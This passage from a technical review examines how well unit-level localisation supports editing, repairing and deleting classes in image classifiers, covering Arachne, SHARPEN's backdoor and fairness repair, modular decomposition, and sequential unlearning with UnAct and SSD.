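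Tracing may have failed to predict editing success partly because the edits had an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing could hardly have identified a much better place to edit. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and measures of success. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing did predict success to some extent, though the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

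#### Random places with the best possible edit

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that even comparing edits at located components with edits at random ones can mislead. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting the output of these heads along a direction computed from the same activations worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads.

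When they used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of editing all the heads. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were just as effective alone, although none stood out in the probe test. The earlier difference arose because the simple edit happened to suit the selected heads, so it is weaker evidence for the location than it appears.

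This 2025 result weakens older evidence based on simple edits at random places. Even if COAR beat random ablation, that would be little evidence that its filters are the only good place to edit, because setting a filter to zero is a fixed change that can't adapt to its location. A better test would be to restrict COAR to a random tenth of the filters and see whether it still finds an equally good edit.

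#### The test in an image classifier

Yang and colleagues compared the weights the hypernetwork selected in their vision transformer with an equal number of randomly selected weights, fine-tuning both sets in the same way. This is a fairer test than random ablation because fine-tuning adapts to whichever weights it can change.

Random selection was clearly worse than targeted selection only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the network's parameters. The main experiments included only one setting below that level, 0.83%, which is about 5% of the weights in the three MLP blocks.

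The random weights also came from blocks 8 to 10, which Yang and colleagues had already chosen by trial, so the comparison tests only the selection of weights within good layers. As in the work of Santurkar and colleagues and Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer mattered, and trying several layers was an effective way to choose one.

Localisation can still be useful for very small edits. Changing fewer weights generally improves locality and reduces generalisation, and when only a few are changed, choosing them well gives a better balance between the two. But the hypernetwork selects weights anew for each misclassified picture, so its success doesn't depend on a class having a fixed set of units that an editor could list in advance.

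## Repairing and updating a classifier part by part

A classifier in use needs more than one edit. Its owner may find that it does badly on one class, want to replace or add a class, and receive new deletion requests every few weeks. An editing method that works well once can still be a poor way to maintain a network, because small losses accumulate. If each edit lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and the losses add, 20 edits lower it by 6 points. Each edit also changes the network in which the owner has to find the units for the next edit.

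### Fault localisation

Software engineers have a similar problem with ordinary programs. Fault localisation is the search for the parts of a program most likely to have caused a failure. One common approach is to run many tests and look for lines of code that the failing tests execute and the passing tests mostly skip. The engineer changes those lines and reruns the tests to check that nothing else has broken.

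This doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, because every image passes through every weight. Tools for networks instead score how strongly each weight or unit affects the failing images.

Much of the research on fault localisation in neural networks looks for mistakes in the training set-up, such as a wrong learning rate, loss function or number of epochs, rather than for faulty units. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four such tools on networks with known faults. The best average recall (the share of known faults that a tool found) was only 31%. It rose to 61% when the study also accepted other changes that improved the network at least as much as the known fix. A later study, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), found that trying settings at random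 often beat the most advanced repair tool from software engineering.

These results are a reason for caution when repairing units. A network may perform poorly on a class because of how it was trained, rather than because of any particular unit. And if several changes fix a problem equally well, finding one that works doesn't show where the problem was.

### Arachne

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, applied fault localisation to individual weights. Their tool, Arachne, considers only the last layer, where each weight connects one unit to one class's logit. It works in three steps:

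1. Rank the weights by how sensitive the error on the failing images is to each one, and keep the top 20 per failing image.
2. Multiply each of these weights by the activation of the unit it comes from, which gives its "forward impact". Keep every weight that no other weight beats on both sensitivity and impact.
3. Search for better values for these weights with particle swarm optimisation. A hundred candidate solutions move through the space of possible values, drawn towards the best ones found so far.

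For example, if three weights score (5, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2) for sensitivity and impact, Arachne keeps the first two and drops the third, which the second beats on both. It judges each candidate solution by

fitness = (*fixed* + 1) / (loss on failing images + 1) + (*intact* + 1) / (loss on correct images + 1)

where *fixed* is the number of failing images that the network now gets right, and *intact* is the number of 200 previously correct images that it still gets right.

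#### Repairing a weak class

In one experiment, Sohn and colleagues deliberately undertrained a CIFAR-10 network, which reached a test accuracy of 70%. Its most common mistake was to label cats as dogs. In each of 30 runs, they gave Arachne five of these mislabeled cat images. For comparison, they trained the network further on the same misclassified and correctly classified images. The table shows the average change in the number of correctly classified test images, out of 1,000 per class.

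| Class | Arachne | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +84 | +196 |
| Dog | −38 | −59 |
| The other eight classes together | −38 | −40 |
| All classes | +8 | +97 |

Sohn and colleagues emphasise that Arachne is more focused than further training. It broke 98 correct predictions, while further training broke 452. Much of this disruption does not show in the total for the other eight classes, because gains offset losses. Further training lost 88 correct predictions for horses and 77 for automobiles, but gained 88 for ships and 75 for birds. Arachne's largest loss was 38, for dogs.

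However, further training helped the cat class more than twice as much as Arachne did. It also raised overall accuracy by about a point, while Arachne hardly changed it. An owner who cares most about the weak class would choose further training, but Arachne is the better choice if a large loss in any other class is unacceptable. Further training probably had an advantage here because the network was undertrained. Sohn and colleagues say that Arachne shifts a network's priorities instead of teaching it anything new, and they recommend it only as a stopgap until proper retraining.

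#### The comparison with random weights

Sohn and colleagues also tested Arachne on one failing image at a time. It corrected the image in 37% of runs on CIFAR-10, while changing randomly chosen weights never did. They conclude that localisation is necessary.

The random baseline was very weak, though. It changed as many weights as there were failing images, which in this test meant one of the 40,960 weights in the last layer. Only a fifth of those weights feed the logit of either the correct class or the wrongly predicted one. A better control would change as many weights as Arachne does, chosen at random from those that feed these two logits. The most useful comparison is with a version that ranked weights by sensitivity alone and also changed just one. It corrected the image in 23% of runs, so choosing the weight well clearly helped.

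#### Twenty repairs in a row

To simulate maintenance, Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to try to correct 20 images that a trained CIFAR-10 network had misclassified, working on one image at a time and keeping each successful repair. They corrected 15 of the 20, but accuracy on 5,000 other test images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 fewer images classified correctly.

The effects varied between repairs. One corrected the classification of a horse labelled "automobile" and of more than 30 unseen images, but made the network worse at recognising deer. Another corrected a deer labelled "bird" but disrupted many other classes and lowered accuracy by 0.64 points. An engineer could limit the decline by testing each repair on separate images and rejecting those that cause more errors than they fix.

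### Repairing unfairness and backdoors

More recent tools also locate weights and then search for new values, but mostly to fix faults that don't belong to one class. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) looks for weights that make a two-class classifier treat groups of people differently, such as women and men. It scores weights using the same two quantities as Arachne, forward impact and the gradient of the loss, but takes the difference in treatment into account. It then adjusts the selected weights to reduce that difference.

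On four collections of face photographs and four of tabular data, FairFLRep consistently improved fairness more than Arachne while preserving accuracy. Openja and colleagues found that both the localisation and the repair had to consider fairness. This suggests that the score used to select weights should reflect the fault being repaired, but these results don't show whether the selected weights are better than random ones or whether ordinary fine-tuning would do as well.

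*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a more demanding test. Their tool, SHARPEN, repairs unfairness, errors caused by adversarial attacks, and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small block of pixels, that makes the network give a label the attacker chose.

SHARPEN locates a backdoor by comparing the attacked network with a copy from before the attack. It uses a fast approximation to Shapley values to estimate each unit's contribution to the output in both networks. It ranks the layers by the average size of the difference, then ranks the units within the top layers in the same way. It repairs the selected units by repeatedly drawing random changes to their weights, scoring them, and shifting later draws towards the better ones. The score penalises the backdoor's success, lost accuracy, abnormal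 activations and large changes.

In a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, SHARPEN reduced the success of three kinds of backdoor by 98.7% on average and lowered accuracy by 0.95%. Accuracy sometimes fell much more, as when removing a pixel-block backdoor from a VGG-16 trained on ten ImageNet classes lowered it by 11.3%.

Sun and colleagues then ran the repair on random units and on the units with the lowest scores:

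| Fault | Random units | Lowest-ranked units | Highest-ranked units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-block backdoor, VGG-13 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial errors, VGG-13 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 95.0% |
| Racial unfairness, census data | 36.4% | 16.7% | 90.8% |

(The figures show how much each repair reduced the fault.)

This is better evidence for localisation than Arachne's comparison, because the search can adapt to whichever units it receives. Wang and Veitch's objection to fixed edits at random places therefore doesn't apply. Localisation made less difference for unfairness, where even editing random units removed over a third of the fault. This may be because a short attack leaves a more concentrated fault than learning a bias from the whole dataset does.

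The backdoor result is hard to apply to a weak class. SHARPEN compared the backdoored network with a copy that had no backdoor, and an owner with such a copy could use that instead. For a class that the network never learned well, no earlier copy shows what the right units should be doing. Sun and colleagues also don't compare their backdoor repairs with ordinary fine-tuning on clean images.

### One module per class

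An engineer could divide the network into parts in advance instead of searching for units each time something goes wrong. Pan and Rajan (2021) split trained ResNets into one module per class in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*. Each module is a reduced copy of the network that predicts only whether a picture belongs to its class. An engineer could then delete a class by discarding its module, or repair it by swapping in a module from a better network.

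To make the module for "truck", the method takes these steps:

1. Run the training pictures of trucks through the network and remove every node that stays inactive on all of them. In a convolutional layer, a node is one position in one channel.
2. Run a similar number of pictures from the other classes and restore some of the nodes they activate. Without this step, the module would label everything "truck".
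3. Merge the outputs for all other classes into a single "not truck" output by averaging their weights, then remove nodes that mainly support that output.

All the modules process each picture, and a vote over their outputs determines its class. Pan compared each module with the whole network using Jaccard similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, whole network | Accuracy, recombined modules | Similarity of modules to the network |
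|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 0.63 |
| ResNet-20, 200 ImageNet classes | 33.2% | 32.6% | 0.75 |

Over nine combinations of network and dataset, recombining the modules cost 1.77 points of accuracy on average, and the mean similarity was 0.63.

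If a module is the network with some parts removed, its similarity to the full network is the share it keeps. Two modules that each keep 75% must have at least half of the network in common, and ten such modules total 7.5 times the size of the original, so they are more like trimmed copies of the network than separate parts. The selection rule makes this much overlap likely because a node that is active on even one truck picture stays in the truck module.

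#### Swapping and adding modules

Because each module is a separate copy, an engineer can change one without altering the others. Making the modules work together is difficult. Replacing a module with one from another network trained on the same dataset raised accuracy by 0.7% on average. But classifiers that Pan built with modules from different datasets were 7.63% less accurate than networks trained for the same classes.

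Pan illustrates the problem using a module for the letter F and a module for the digit 2. Each can recognise its own symbol, but the F module has learned to reject only other letters, so it may accept a 2. Pan's remedy is to run pictures of 2s through the F module and remove the nodes that respond to them. Adding a class therefore means changing the existing modules too, which reduces the benefit of having separate modules.

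Pan's main example of a classifier that needs repair is Google Photos, which labelled a Black woman "gorilla". Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan acknowledges that removing the gorilla module would also leave the underlying mistake uncorrected. Replacing the module requires a second network that doesn't make the mistake, and the owner may not have one.

#### Training a network to be modular

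Modules overlap less if the network learns to keep its classes apart. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, add three penalties to the usual training loss. Each applies to the activations in a layer:

- *Affinity* penalises differences between the activations for two images of the same class.
- *Dispersion* penalises similarity between the activations for two images of different classes.
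- *Compactness* penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes unnecessary units towards zero.

The method, called MODA, measures the similarity of two lists of activations by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose three units detect cargo beds, wheels and windows, and output (3, 4, 0) for trucks and (0, 4, 3) for cars. The cosine is 16/25, or 0.64, all of it from the shared wheel unit. To bring the cosine to zero, the network has to use that unit for at most one class. It could learn separate wheel units for trucks and cars, or recognize one of them without using wheels.

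After training, MODA builds each module from the units that are often active for its class. In tests on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, the average module contained as little as 2.1% of the original network's weights, and the overlap between modules was as low as 1.4%. Accuracy stayed at the original level without further training. With an earlier method that also modularises during training, recombining the modules lowered accuracy by over 40% until they were retrained.

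The 2.1% and 1.4% figures are best cases and may come from different networks. If both are percentages of the same network's total weights, then about two-thirds of a typical module's weights also belong to another module. Some sharing is expected in the early layers.

This may also be why MODA kept its accuracy, even though Leavitt and Morcos found that a small increase in selectivity was enough to lower accuracy. They rewarded selectivity in individual units, while MODA separates whole patterns of activation and can leave many early units shared between classes.

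Ngo and colleagues also repaired weak networks by replacing the module for one class with a module from a stronger network. Accuracy on that class rose by 12.0% on average, and accuracy on the other classes rose by 3.5%. With CNNSplitter, an earlier method that divides networks after training, the gains were 0.9% and 2.0%. Ngo and colleagues' results are the best for part-by-part repair covered here, but the engineer has to plan for modules before training and needs a stronger network that recognizes the class. If that network covers all the same classes, it would be simpler to use it instead.

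### Five deletions in a row

To test whether repeated edits to shared units interfere with each other, Muizz and colleagues deleted five classes in sequence from the same ResNet-18. They repeated this with five different selections of classes for each dataset. They compared UnAct, which weakens the channels most active for a class, with Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens individual weights that are unusually important to the class. Both methods scored the current network again for each request and kept the settings that had worked best for a single deletion.

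| Dataset and method | Accuracy on all five deleted classes at the end | Retained accuracy after one deletion | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, UnAct | 0.3% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SSD | 76.1% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-20, UnAct | 1.2% | 85.1% | 83.7% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-20, SSD | 62.1% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100, UnAct | 0.5% | 76.4% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
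| CIFAR-100, SSD | 0.5% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.1% |

UnAct kept the requested classes suppressed on all three datasets, but its retained accuracy on CIFAR-20 fell sharply. The fifth deletion alone lowered it by 10 points, and it ended at 59.6% in the worst case.

#### Running out of channels

The size of the edits may explain this. On CIFAR-20, each deletion can weaken up to 120 of the layer's 512 channels, so five deletions could weaken up to 600, more than the layer has. By the last request, few channels would be left untouched, and the 15 remaining classes would depend on many that UnAct had already weakened.

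UnAct uses equally large selections on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the retained classes rose. Only five of the ten classes remain after the fifth deletion, which makes them easier to tell apart and reduces the total number of channels they need.

On CIFAR-100, UnAct selects 52 channels per deletion, and each deletion after the first lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points. Muizz and colleagues attribute this to small losses adding up across edits and to more classes sharing each channel. They don't offer the same explanation for CIFAR-20, but running out of channels would explain the sudden fall there.

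Deleting all five classes in a single request didn't avoid the problem. With the same settings, UnAct's distance from a retrained network was 84.8 points on CIFAR-10, 60.5 on CIFAR-20 and 43.7 on CIFAR-100, mostly because the edited network still recognised the deleted classes.

Disabling logits, by contrast, can't lower accuracy on the retained classes, however many classes the owner deletes this way. If the correct logit is the highest for a picture of a retained class, it is still the highest after other logits are disabled.

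#### What went wrong with SSD

On CIFAR-20, the network still recognised most of the classes that SSD was supposed to delete, so SSD's higher retained accuracy (85.7% against 70.1%) is misleading.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on all the requested classes together was 47.7%, 63.3%, 71.0% and 76.1% after two, three, four and five deletion requests. These figures are close to the 47.5%, 63.3%, 71.3% and 76.0% expected if exactly one class were deleted at each point and the network recognised the others 95% of the time. Either each new deletion brought the previous class back, or the first deletion lasted and the later ones failed, but we can't tell which from the averages.

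SSD's formula makes the second explanation plausible. After the first deletion, the network misclassifies every picture of that class. If those pictures are still in the training set, they produce large gradients and raise the overall importance of many weights, so fewer weights pass the threshold for the next class. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was already close to the highest ratio a weight could reach. It was much further below the maximum on CIFAR-100, where SSD kept working.

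If this is right, SSD preserved the other classes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 partly because its later edits did very little. Removing deleted classes from the training set before computing importance might solve the problem.

### How long a list of units stays valid

An engineer who has found the units for each class might want to save the list for later edits. The experiments on repeated edits don't show whether this would work, because Arachne, UnAct and SSD all locate their targets again for each edit.

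A list of class-specific units may go out of date after fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues removed a group of important weights and retrained the rest, their networks usually recovered, so other weights must have taken over. Classes deleted with UnAct also came back after a little training on their pictures, so a list of weakened units doesn't guarantee that a class is still suppressed.

How quickly a list goes out of date probably depends on which layers the engineer trains. If only the last layer changes, every earlier unit responds to each picture as before, so a list based on activation would stay the same. A list based on contribution to the logits could change, because that contribution also depends on the last layer's weights. If earlier layers change as well, freezing the listed units, as NeuSemSlice proposes for some updates, doesn't preserve their behaviour, because their inputs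 change even though their own weights don't. Other units may also learn the same function.

A direct test would be to list the units for each class, fine-tune the network, and make a new list with the same method. The engineer would then ablate the units on each list in the updated network to see whether removing the old ones still impairs recognition of the right class and spares the others. Because lists also vary with the choice of images, the engineer would need to make a second list from different images before fine-tuning and compare it with the first as a control.

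When a method scores units quickly, there is little reason to store a list of them. The fastest versions of UnAct scored the channels and deleted a whole class from ResNet-18 in 0.12 to 0.58 seconds. It would be safer to keep a set of labelled images and locate the units again before every edit.
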